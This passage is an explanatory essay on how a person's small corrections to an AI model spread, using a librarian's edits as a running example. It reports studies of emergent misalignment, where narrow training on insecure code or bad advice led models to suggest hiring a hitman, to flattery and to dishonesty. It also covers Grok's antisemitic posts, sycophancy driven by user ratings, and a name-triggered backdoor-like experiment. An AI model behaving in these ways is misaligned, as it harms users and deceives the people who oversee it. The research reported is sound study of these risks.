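The classifiers improved on the reviews shown on screen but got slightly worse on the others. The drop was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that 17 minutes of editing made no difference to accuracy there. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, which means fitting the quirks of particular examples instead of the general pattern. In a set of 100 reviews, a few odd ones can make a useful word look harmful. A person who checks dozens of changes against the same 100 reviews gradually adapts the classifier to those reviews.

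Participants didn't simply follow the score, though. The average person removed 28 words, and the score supported removing only about 14 of them. A word's obvious emotional meaning influenced their choices about three times as much as the score did. Even people whose classifiers ended up better had alternated between improving and worsening them, and Wu and colleagues could not find anything the successful participants had done differently.

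These participants had training, so non-experts might do worse. In a companion experiment, 100 online workers judged words for an imaginary classifier with made-up scores. They gave meaning and score nearly the same relative weight as the trained group did, although they differed more from one another. This suggests that the training did little to change how people make such decisions. Because the classifier was imaginary, the experiment can't show how the online workers' choices would have affected a real one.

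Wu and colleagues then simulated 97,200 rounds of editing, varying the data, the classifier and the kind of user. Some simulated users followed only the score, some followed only the meaning of words, and others balanced the two as the real participants had. None of these approaches produced a reliable gain on average. One strategy, which closely resembles the librarian's repair, took the most badly misjudged document, changed the clues until the classifier got that document right, and kept the changes only if the overall score on a small set rose. Wu and colleagues expected this strategy to do worst because it concentrates on single documents, but it did no worse than the others.

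Editing helped slightly when the simulation used only 500 training documents, but did slight harm when it used 5,000. This is consistent with the fact that a classifier trained on more data has fewer errors to fix and more correct behavior that local edits could break.

These results show that a rising score doesn't prove a correction helped if the user keeps testing on the same few cases. They don't show that all user feedback is useless, and they cover only one kind of edit, keeping or dropping words, in small classifiers much simpler than a language model.

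### Editing a chatbot's instructions

Language models let people make corrections in ordinary sentences, without having to think about word lists. In *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, an early study of how non-experts do this, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked ten people with little or no prompting experience to improve the instructions of a chatbot that talked users through a recipe. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that is now long out of date. Participants could use the researchers' design tool to test instructions systematically, comparing how different versions performed across conversations.

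Participants mostly worked opportunistically, changing the instructions when they noticed a problem in the current conversation and then trying again. If the chatbot did what they wanted, they tended to treat the problem as solved and move on. If it didn't, some concluded that the model could not do that kind of thing at all. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues identify this tendency to generalize from very little evidence as one of the main obstacles. Another was that people expected the chatbot to take instructions as a person would.

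One trial of an instruction is weak evidence of whether it works, because a chatbot can respond differently to the same instruction in different conversations. Suppose an instruction works in 60% of conversations and 100 people each test it once. About 60 will see it succeed and may keep it without knowing that it often fails. The other 40 or so will see it fail and may discard it, even though it was better than no instruction.

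Testing a correction on one conversation also can't show whether it made others worse. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research and reports that non-experts often revise a prompt with one situation in mind. The revision can then worsen replies that were fine before, or replies in situations the person never considered. Some revisions are too vague for the model to tell different situations apart, and others fit one situation so tightly that they fail elsewhere. In the library, "be careful with health questions" would be too vague, and "if a parent asks about ibuprofen for a fever, suggest a book" would be too narrow.

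Newer models should misread fewer instructions than GPT-3 did, but testing one conversation and moving on is the user's habit. An online experiment with Botender, a tool for communities that run their own chatbots, gives some indirect evidence that the habit persists. Botender generates situations designed to expose gaps between what people want from a chatbot and what their instructions produce. Participants found that these situations revealed more ways to improve the chatbot than ordinary test cases did. People were evidently still leaving important situations unexamined, although participants' opinions of test cases don't measure how many good replies an edit had broken.

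When many people share a system, they may disagree about which changes damage it. Kuo and colleagues mention bots that a few technically skilled Wikipedia editors built to undo suspected vandalism. The bots fixed a problem those editors saw every day, but they also discouraged newcomers, whom Wikipedia needed. An editor who spends her time removing vandalism would see the improvement immediately, but she would be much less likely to notice the people who made one clumsy edit, had it undone and never came back.

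People can know that an output is wrong without knowing how to fix it. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied 120 beginning programmers who described small programs in words for a language model to write. Software checked whether the code was correct, so the students didn't have to. They still struggled to write prompts and to edit them after a failure, even on problems at their level.

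A related study, *Substance Beats Style*, examined how students' prompts changed from one attempt to the next. Some students got stuck making trivial edits. Success depended on how much of the necessary information a prompt contained, while correct technical vocabulary was only correlated with success. Both studies involved people learning to program, and current models would probably solve many of the same problems from poorer descriptions. But no model can supply a local rule the user leaves out, such as the librarian's exception for doses quoted from the library's own books.

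### Comparing labels, rules and prompts

The kind of correction might matter as much as the person making it. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of correction, each tried by the same 37 people, who were mostly undergraduates and had no programming experience. Participants imagined that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral, and they built filters to remove the comments they didn't want.

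Each participant first labeled 100 comments "keep" or "remove", which gave the researchers a personal standard to measure the filters against. They then spent 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order:

- With labels, participants marked further comments "keep" or "remove", and a small classifier learned from them. It chose to ask about the comments it was least sure of.
- With rules, they listed words and phrases that a comment must or must not contain. The system suggested similar words and caught variant spellings.
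- With prompts, they described unwanted comments in plain language and could add examples. A GPT-4 model from late 2023 applied the descriptions.

Prompts were the fastest method. On average, participants using them reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes, and they read far fewer comments.

| | Labels | Rules | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments reviewed, on average | 133 | 127 | 53 |
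| Final recall, compared with prompts | 0.205 lower | 0.232 lower | – |
| Final F1 score, compared with prompts | 0.141 lower | 0.105 lower | – |
| Final accuracy | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Prompts had significantly higher recall, catching more of the unwanted comments, and higher F1 scores, but all three methods classified about the same share of comments correctly. Participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 comments on average, so the higher recall meant catching seven or eight more. Removing that many more harmless comments as well would leave overall accuracy unchanged. A person who hates seeing abuse would prefer the prompt filter, but one who worries about silencing harmless commenters might not.

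None of the three methods was easy to refine. With prompts, recall rose quickly and then leveled off, and precision barely improved after the first few minutes. Participants made fewer changes over time. Wang and colleagues noticed that people using rules or prompts tended to add new categories of unwanted comments instead of narrowing existing ones, because narrowing took more thought. Each new category removed more comments they disliked, but also some they would have kept. Participants could see which comments each rule or prompt removed, so hidden side effects don't fully explain the problem.

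The three methods were hard to refine for different reasons. A rule filter showed which phrase had triggered a removal, so people usually understood its mistakes. They couldn't always fix them, because a word such as "kill" appears in both threats and harmless remarks, and a list of words can't separate the two. People who labeled comments couldn't tell which labels had caused a mistake, and they had no direct way to correct it. One participant worried that if all the comments he labeled happened to mention Texas, the system would learn to look for Texas. The librarian's two edits carry the same risk because both are about ibuprofen.

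With prompts, people could reread their instructions but were often baffled by the results. One participant asked the filter to remove harmful descriptions, and it removed "Jessica is the best". Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the filter still let that comment through. Several wanted to separate mild insults from serious attacks but couldn't describe the difference in a way the model followed. A late-2026 model would probably handle these cases better, especially since Wang and colleagues favored quick responses over the best possible ones, but the user would still have to say where a mild insult becomes a serious one.

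When descriptions failed, many participants changed their prompts to resemble the other two methods. Some listed the exact words to remove, and others pasted in comments the filter had misjudged. Four people included more than five examples. People seem to fall back on examples when they can recognize a mistake but can't explain it.

The participants had no clear favorite among labeling, prompts and rules. They found labeling the least frustrating, and it suited people who recognized unwanted comments on sight but couldn't define them. Prompts suited general preferences that people could state, such as "no calls for violence". Rules worked well when someone didn't want to read about a specific event. The librarian's ban on dosing advice is general and easy to state, so she would probably do best to start with an instruction and use examples for borderline cases such as the medical handbook.

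### When corrections improved the system

Several studies found that users' corrections helped, but in most of them the system had a lot of room to improve. Ahn and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Annika Waern in 2004, in which people edited a news filter's profiles. Their edits improved poor or incomplete profiles but usually harmed good ones, and the participants couldn't tell which kind they had. In Wang and colleagues' study, the rule and label filters started weaker than the prompt filters, and their recall kept rising throughout the 15 minutes.

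Corrections also help when they contain information that the system could not have learned from its data. Raghavan, Madani and Jones found in *InterActive Feature Selection* that feedback about which words matter could considerably improve a text classifier, beyond what it gained by choosing informative documents for people to label. That improvement assumes an ideal teacher who always picks the most useful words. Wu and colleagues note that this line of research used at most 50 training documents, and that in a later study, the words real users chose helped less than ideal ones. A person can help a classifier that has seen 50 reviews by telling it that "awful" is a bad sign, but after several thousand reviews the classifier has already learned this.

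How long a correction lasts also matters. In a 1996 experiment by Jürgen Koenemann and Nicholas Belkin, which Ahn and colleagues also describe, people using a search engine performed 15% better when they could see and change the extra search terms that the system suggested. They also needed fewer attempts to reach an equally good query. Editing a news profile similarly involves adding and removing words, but a searcher knows what she is looking for, can judge the results against that one need, and starts afresh with her next search. Removing a word from a profile still affects recommendations days later, when the user has forgotten doing it.

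Some systems also give users more information than Wu and colleagues' did. Wu and colleagues mention a text classifier that showed users explanations of its predictions, and its F1 scores generally rose as people gave more feedback. It's hard to attribute that rise to the explanations alone, because the studies differed in other ways too.

The librarian's situation has few of these advantages. Her instruction stays in force for every patron, and her assistant already answers most questions well. She still has good reason to correct it, because it lacks the library's own policy, which she can provide. But as assistants improve, each correction has less room for error. If her assistant is right 99.9% of the time and an edit fixes 80% of the remaining mistakes, the edit must spoil fewer than about one in 1,250 good answers to leave patrons better off.

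## How far can a small correction spread in a language model?

A language model uses the same weights to produce its replies about ibuprofen, diabetes books and opening hours, so training that changes one reply can change the others. Editing an instruction doesn't change the weights, but it can also affect other replies because the model reads the instruction before every answer.

### Why training on one case alters others

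Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in small steps. For an example x, the training software calculates a loss L(x), which measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. It also calculates the gradient ∇L(x), a list showing how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. To lower the loss, it then changes the weights by −η∇L(x), where η is the step size.

For any other input x′, let f(x′) measure some aspect of the model's output, such as its tendency to withhold an answer. The gradient ∇f(x′) lists how much that tendency depends on each weight. To a first approximation, the training step on x changes it by

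Δf(x′) ≈ −η ∇f(x′) · ∇L(x)

The dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding the results. If the two outputs depend on entirely different weights, the total is zero and the second output stays the same. Outputs that depend on the same weights move together, whether or not the teacher wanted them to.

A toy model with three weights shows how this affects the librarian's edits. One weight applies when a question asks for a dose, one when it concerns health, and one when it mentions ibuprofen. The model's tendency to withhold an answer is the sum of the weights that apply, where 0 means it answers and 1 means it withholds. All three weights start at zero. The librarian's edit sets a target of 1 for a question about an ibuprofen dose, and the loss is half the squared distance from the target. One step with η = 0.2 adds 0.2 to each weight.

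| Patron's question | After one step | After training until the edit fits | After also approving a diabetes reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much ibuprofen may I take? | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How much paracetamol may I take? | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Who discovered ibuprofen? | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Where are the books on diabetes? | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| When do you open? | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

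The step strengthens all three of her candidate rules. Her second edit, about a child with a fever, has the same three features, so it only strengthens the same rules again. Approving a reply about diabetes books corrects the behavior on that question, but it also weakens the wanted effect on paracetamol and shifts more of the correction onto the word "ibuprofen", whose weight rises from 0.33 to 0.50. Editing a paracetamol reply would show which rule she meant, because only the dosing weight could then explain all three examples.

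Real models have billions of weights, none labeled "dose". The formula is also accurate only for small steps, and most training software rescales the gradient before using it. Overlap between gradients still helps explain how training spreads. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterward, about 45% of its answers to a varied set of questions were harmful. They used gradients to estimate how much each example had contributed, then retrained the model without some of the examples. Leaving out a random 20% barely changed the rate. Leaving out the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and leaving out the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

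Those differences are modest, and the researchers could not say what made an example influential. Overconfident or plainly wrong advice tended to have more influence, but this explained only part of the differences. The ranking also varied from model to model, so a person reading the examples would have had little basis for identifying the influential ones.

### What a line of instructions can reach

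An instruction added to the prompt can influence any answer, because the model takes the whole prompt into account as it writes. Deleting the instruction ends its effect on new conversations. "Give no dosing advice" will mostly affect answers about medicines, since the model uses the meaning of the words, but an instruction about tone or attitude isn't limited to a particular topic.

In July 2025, a few lines of outdated instructions caused a public failure of xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers people who mention it on the social network X. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. In an apology four days later, xAI said the underlying model was not at fault. An update late on July 7 had brought the old instructions back into use, and they stayed active for 16 hours.

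xAI experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, and a third told it to answer like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to favor engaging users over its own values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. The company then removed the outdated code.

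This is xAI's diagnosis of its own product, but it fits the way prompts work. None of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Matching the tone of a post is reasonable advice when the post is friendly, but the instruction also applied to abusive threads, which its writer may not have had in mind.

The effects of examples in a prompt can spread in a similar way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes an experiment by Afonin and colleagues in which examples of bad medical or security advice, placed only in the prompt, produced broadly harmful behavior 2% to 17% of the time. Examples of insecure code had no such effect.

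A prompt that works can also stop working when the model changes. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes instructions that researchers refined using ten artificial test cases per round. The instructions changed a coding agent's behavior on a much larger set of unrelated tasks, but the benefit collapsed with a different model. If the library's vendor replaces the model behind its assistant, the librarian will need to test her instruction again.

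### Changing a single fact in the weights

Direct weight editing is meant to be the most precise method. In a simplified version, part of the model multiplies an internal pattern k, which represents the subject of a question, by a table of weights W. To make k produce a new result v, an engineer adds (v − Wk)kᵀ/(k·k) to the table. The result for any other pattern k′ then changes by

(v − Wk) × (k·k′)/(k·k)

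The edit spreads to patterns that overlap with k. Published methods adjust the calculation to protect other stored facts, but overlapping patterns still don't necessarily correspond to logically connected facts. For example, an edit that names a new prime minister should also change the answer to "Who is married to the prime minister?", but the formula doesn't ensure that it will.

Tests from 2023 found that changing one fact in a language model often failed to change what followed from it. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues reported that edited models usually repeated the new fact correctly but did badly on questions that required combining it with another fact. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits for these "ripple effects" and found that the leading methods did not change related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Edits can also spread too far.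 In 2024 Wanli Yang and colleagues found that a single edit sometimes damaged a model's performance across many tasks.

The models and editing methods in these tests are now old, and newer methods may keep facts more consistent. But weight editing would still be a poor fit for the librarian, because she wants to change a policy that covers many questions and these methods replace one answer at a time.

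### From insecure code to harmful advice

The best-known case of a narrow lesson spreading is in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that had security flaws, without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against human interests or values.

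In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, using 6,000 programming tasks. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also told a user who was tired of her husband to consider a hitman, and said that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

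A librarian who edited ten replies every working day would need more than two years to produce the six thousand examples used in this experiment, so the experiment can't show what two edits would do. It does show that what the model learns isn't limited to the subject of the training examples.

Two comparison models did not become broadly harmful. One learned from secure code. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but in its examples the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to use in a lesson on security. Betley and colleagues suggest that what spread was the bad intent implied by the unexplained answers.

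The librarian's edits don't state a purpose either, so a model trained on them might learn caution, unhelpfulness or a general preference for books. Adding "the library doesn't give medical advice" to each reply might narrow what the model learns. That is an extrapolation, because the experiment compared harmful and harmless purposes, not two harmless ones.

One explanation for the spread is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. Miles Wang and colleagues, in work that the *Nature* article summarizes, found that training on insecure code strengthens certain internal features. One of these corresponds to a "toxic persona" and also becomes active on questions unrelated to code. If one set of weights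 supports many kinds of harmful answer, strengthening it is an efficient way to fit thousands of bad examples.

The explanation is still in dispute. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the competing accounts cannot be tested against one another because they rest on different models, data and training methods.

Milder traits may spread more readily than malice. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that each learned an evil, flattering or fabricating character from examples in one subject. On unseen subjects, including health, careers and car maintenance, the models showed flattery and fabrication much more strongly than evil. The milder traits also matter more for ordinary corrections, because a librarian is unlikely to approve malicious replies but could easily approve flattering ones.

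### How large is the effect?

The share of harmful answers depends heavily on the model, the training data and the questions.

| Model | Trained on | Questions | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No extra training | 8 selected | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 8 selected | About 20% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 48 chosen in advance | About 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | 8 selected | About 50% |
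| OLMo 3 7B | Bad career advice | 44 | About 45% |

The second and third rows describe the same experiment. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original researchers picked the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behavior, and that the rate on the 48 questions they had chosen in advance was less than a third as high.

Schreiber and Goldstein then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became broadly misaligned both times, and three others did so once. The first two were also among the largest, with more than 200 billion weights each.

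However, every model that Paulo and colleagues tested became more harmful after training on bad advice, even those with only one billion weights. Bad career advice is much closer than insecure code to the test questions, many of which ask for advice. The rate of harmful answers also rose when Betley and colleagues asked their questions in a format that resembled code, even in models that had seemed unaffected. A test that looks nothing like the training examples may therefore miss the damage.

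Critics also question how researchers count harmful answers, since another language model usually does the scoring. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers with different judges and cutoffs, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small Llama model on odd but harmless material. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art, and 4.5% after training on toilet-themed answers. A rate of about 5% may therefore reflect only strange training data.

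*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a student project at Georgia Tech, found that the usual scoring mixes up different failures. The students trained a small model on ordinary datasets, such as fiction and database queries. The judge scoring the model's answers marked some as misaligned because they responded to a serious question with a story or database code. When the students told the judge to count only a general shift in values, the measured rates of misalignment fell. One of the original emergent misalignment researchers replied that he had checked the judge by hand for GPT-4o, and that such errors matter more for comparing models than for establishing that the effect exists.

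The students' distinction is sound, but it matters less to someone correcting a working assistant. If a patron asks whether it is safe to dive without training and the assistant replies with a short story, it has served the patron badly, however researchers classify the failure.

Domingues and colleagues answered several of these objections with a test of 3,202 items that covers eight kinds of bad behavior and leaves out the subject of the training data. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers. Those models showed almost no broad misalignment, so the content of the answers caused the effect, rather than fine-tuning itself. They trained each combination only once, so the results for individual models are less certain. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehavior could misbehave in very different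 ways.

Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early would prevent the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein found that their models learned most of the coding task before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced broad misalignment, stopping in time avoided any statistically significant harm and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. Betley and colleagues tracked a different model during training and concluded that the two kinds of learning were too intertwined for early stopping to work. The first result covers more models, but a test with 240 prompts could miss a small increase in bad answers.

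### How few examples are enough?

Datasets much smaller than 6,000 examples can cause broad changes. Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5% of their bad-advice dataset, about 295 examples, made the model at least as harmful as training on the full set. One pass through 1% of the data, about 59 examples, had little effect. But the most influential 1% produced most of the full effect when they repeated it until training was as long as with the full set. The least influential 1%, repeated just as often, had very little effect.

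A librarian might easily edit 59 replies in a month. But the researchers picked their 59 examples because they already knew which ones mattered, and all of them were deliberately bad advice. A typical set of well-meant corrections should have a much weaker effect.

Harmless examples can also change a model broadly. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to name birds using outdated names. The dataset contained 208 such names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). After training, the model behaved as if it were the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For instance, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

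No single answer in that dataset is harmful, and a reader checking them one at a time would find only old-fashioned bird names. But the names all date from the 19th century, and a model trained on a lot of writing from that period can fit all 208 answers by responding as if it were still the 19th century. This also changes what it says about inventions. The effect was much weaker in open models, so it doesn't hold equally for all models.

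The same paper reports that only 90 examples broadly changed a model's persona. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used sets of about 150 examples to produce unrelated behaviors in a very small model, though they had searched by computer for sets that would do this. They also cite a commercial product, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which became less honest because of a dataset of business skills.

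Mixing in ordinary examples usually reduces such effects. In Miles Wang and colleagues' experiments, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the model became broadly misaligned. But Clarke and colleagues found an exception. They trained a small Qwen model on 600 requests that began with the name "Michael" and were answered with outdated bird names. The model gave 19th-century answers to only 8% of other questions from Michael. When they added 20,000 requests from people with other names, answered with bird names still in use, the rate rose to 72% for Michael but stayed low for other names.

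Examples with only the outdated names don't determine whether the old-fashioned answers go with birds or with Michael. The added examples show that birds alone don't call for such answers, which leaves Michael as the explanation. In the three-weight toy model, approving the diabetes reply shifted more of the librarian's lesson onto the word "ibuprofen" for the same reason.

A library could run into this problem by accident. Suppose a vendor collects a few hundred edited replies from one branch, whose name appears in every conversation, and mixes them with thousands of unedited replies from other branches. The assistant could learn to withhold doses only at that branch. The vendor might not notice if it tested the assistant without the branch's name. Removing the names from the training data would probably help, because the effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the names in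 a similar experiment.

### When many small judgments point the same way

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which made the model sycophantic, shows how users' ratings can together change a product's behavior. The update combined a new signal from those ratings with better use of memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company also said that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

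The formula suggests how mild preferences could have such a large effect. Suppose each rating pushes the weights mostly in a direction specific to its topic, and also toward agreeableness, but one-twentieth as strongly. Over 10,000 ratings, the topic-specific pushes largely cancel out because their directions are unrelated. Their total grows only with the square root of the number of ratings, so it is about 100 times the size of one topic-specific push. The pushes toward agreeableness all point the same way, so they add up to 500 times the size of one topic-specific push, or about five times the topic-specific total.

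These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's training is far more complicated. But the same arithmetic applies to any large collection of corrections. Even if each person judges one answer sensibly, the model will learn most strongly whatever the judgments have in common.

### How far could the librarian's two edits spread?

No experiment described here shows two edits changing a model's character. The realistic risk is smaller than that and depends on how the edits reach the assistant.

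| Route | How long the change lasts | How widely it could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Two edited replies in the prompt | As long as they stay in the prompt | Any later answer in that conversation, most likely those about ibuprofen or health |
| "Give no dosing advice" in the system prompt | Until someone deletes it | Every patron's conversation, but mainly questions about medicines |
| Two thumbs-down ratings | Until later training changes the behavior | Almost nothing alone, but any subject when combined with many similar ratings |
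| Fine-tuning on the two edits | Until someone restores the earlier weights | Anything that shares features with the two replies, and possibly every answer if training is long |
| Direct weight edit | Until someone restores the earlier weights | One answer if it works as intended, with unreliable effects on related ones |

Fine-tuning carries the most risk for her because, in both of her replies on this subject, she deleted the information and left only an offer to help find a book. Both edits therefore fit the rule "Answer every question with an offer to find a book." A brief round of training would probably only nudge the assistant toward that rule. But if a developer repeated the two replies until the model reproduced them exactly, with no ordinary replies mixed in, the assistant might answer a question about opening hours by offering to find a book.

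That failure would at least be obvious within a day. A slight rise in unnecessary refusals would be much harder to spot, and no one could undo it without retraining the model or going back to an earlier version. An instruction in the system prompt could also cause unnecessary refusals, but whoever controls the prompt could reword or delete it as soon as a patron complained.

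## How well can people predict the side effects of a correction?

The librarian could drop a harmful edit before saving it if she knew which replies it would spoil. Suppose a patron is about to ask about cough syrup. The librarian could try to predict what the assistant will say, whether its answer will be wrong, or how an instruction she is about to add will change the answer. Only the third prediction is about side effects, but many studies of how well people predict AI behavior test one of the first two.

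Someone can be good at predicting replies but bad at predicting how an edit will change them. Suppose an edit spoils 20 replies out of 1,000, and the librarian predicts any given reply correctly 95% of the time. She will be wrong about roughly 50 replies before the edit and 50 after it. If those are mostly different replies, her mistakes will create about 100 apparent changes, five times as many as the edit does. Overall accuracy can also be misleading. If she expects no side effects, she will be correct for 980 of the 1,000 replies but miss all 20 that the edit spoils.

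### Learning to predict a robot

The easiest of these predictions to test is how a system will act on a new case, because the researcher can run the system and compare. Eager's users could make this comparison on screen, but some accepted its help without looking. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested whether people predict a robot's behavior better after studying mistakes.

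One of Narayan's two simulated robots was a taxi that delivered a package across a small grid. It lost a point for every move and extra points for driving through mud, and it gained points for passing a recharge station. Participants never saw these values. They watched the robot take its best route through several grids, then drew the route they thought it would take through a new one. Narayan replaced the mud and recharge stations with colored shapes so that participants could not rely on everyday knowledge.

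The idea of using mistakes came from mathematics teaching. In one study that Narayan describes, pupils who explained and corrected wrong answers to decimal problems did better on a later test than pupils who only solved the problems. For the robots, Narayan used the most common wrong routes from an earlier experiment. For instance, many people had sent the taxi through mud because they underestimated the penalty for driving through it.

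Narayan recruited 39 people online and divided them into three groups. During practice, one group predicted routes, another predicted routes and explained their reasoning, and the third saw a wrong route, explained the error and tried to draw the right one. Everyone who drew a wrong route then saw the correct one. All three groups took the same test immediately after practice, and 30 people returned for another test a day or so later.

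Erroneous examples did not measurably help. The groups did not differ significantly on either test, and the results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The two groups that wrote explanations did slightly better on the later test than on the first, while the group that only predicted routes did slightly worse. Narayan suggests that explaining and correcting mistakes may help people remember a policy, but this difference wasn't significant either. With only 8 to 12 people left in each group, the pattern could easily be due to chance, and the study could just as easily have missed a moderate benefit.

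The choice of robot mattered more than the teaching method. On the first test, people did much better with the taxi than with a robot that could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each move. The skateboard robot's options had more similar total penalties, so small misunderstandings led to wrong predictions. People had only a few penalties and rewards to learn for each robot, and neither robot changed during the study. A person could misjudge far more about an assistant that answers any question a patron types, even before anyone corrects it.

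### Guessing where a model will fail

People usually decide what to trust a language model with after seeing only a few of its answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people extrapolate from those answers, a pattern it calls the human generalization function. Given one question and the model's answer, the function returns the probability that a person would then assign to the model getting another question right.

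The researchers collected 18,972 judgments from people on Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Respondents first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers used a program to search for pairs that would.

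People generalized in fairly consistent ways. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the judgments and tested it on new pairs. Given one pair that had changed most people's estimates and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time. Its predictions also suggest that wrong answers influence people more than right ones. Across random pairs, it predicted an average 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, people trust a model less on chemistry after it fails an easy question about color, but hardly trust it more after it gets the color question right.

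Language models can fail where a person with the same successes would not, so this sensible way to judge a person can mislead when applied to a model. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, solved an economics problem about saving and spending but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also correctly tracked soccer players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed a nearly identical one. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

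A more capable model can therefore do worse on the questions people give it. In an example adapted from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user tests the first model, learns its limits, and gives it ten arithmetic questions, which it answers correctly. Impressed by the second model's multivariable calculus, the user gives it ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus, and multivariable calculus, and it gets 20 out of 30 right.

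Vafa and colleagues then checked whether real models showed this pattern. For each question, they used BERT to predict a person's confidence b that the model would answer correctly, and compared it with whether the model did. A model received b points for a right answer and α(1 − b) points for a wrong one, so it scored well if people trusted its right answers and doubted its wrong ones. The weight α is the harm of a mistake relative to the benefit of a right answer. A user should therefore use the model only when confidence is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1.

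| Model | Score when users need 50% confidence | Score when users need 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models tested when mistakes were penalized lightly and the worst when they were penalized most heavily. At the 99% level, nearly all of the score comes from how much people doubted wrong answers, so GPT-4's low score means people were slightly less suspicious of its mistakes. One plausible reason is that people see few wrong answers from a model that rarely fails, so little happens to lower their confidence.

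The reversal is much weaker evidence than the arithmetic example might suggest. At the 99% level, only 0.013 separates the best model from the worst, and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. BERT also supplied the confidence values, and none of the respondents entrusted a question to a model. All eight models are long out of date. Vafa and colleagues expected that people's generalizations might change as they became more familiar with language models, so the comparison needs repeating with current models and users.

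The survey also held the model fixed. Someone who knows where an assistant tends to fail can choose which questions to correct, but can't predict from that alone how the correction will change its answers to other questions.

### Did researchers expect emergent misalignment?

Before publishing its results in February 2025, the team that discovered emergent misalignment surveyed other researchers about the effects of training. The respondents, who did not know what the team had found, rated how surprising each item would be on a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones. Owain Evans, a member of the team, described the survey in posts reproduced in *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the team's paper.

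The survey respondents rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the model's mention of Hitler and its hostility to humans. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* identifies the respondents as AI safety researchers, who might have been the most likely to expect such an outcome. The survey was informal. Evans called it a "little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and his posts don't give the number of respondents or their ratings. Rating a result on a list is also easier than thinking of it unprompted, so the survey probably overstates how well these researchers would have anticipated the problem on their own.

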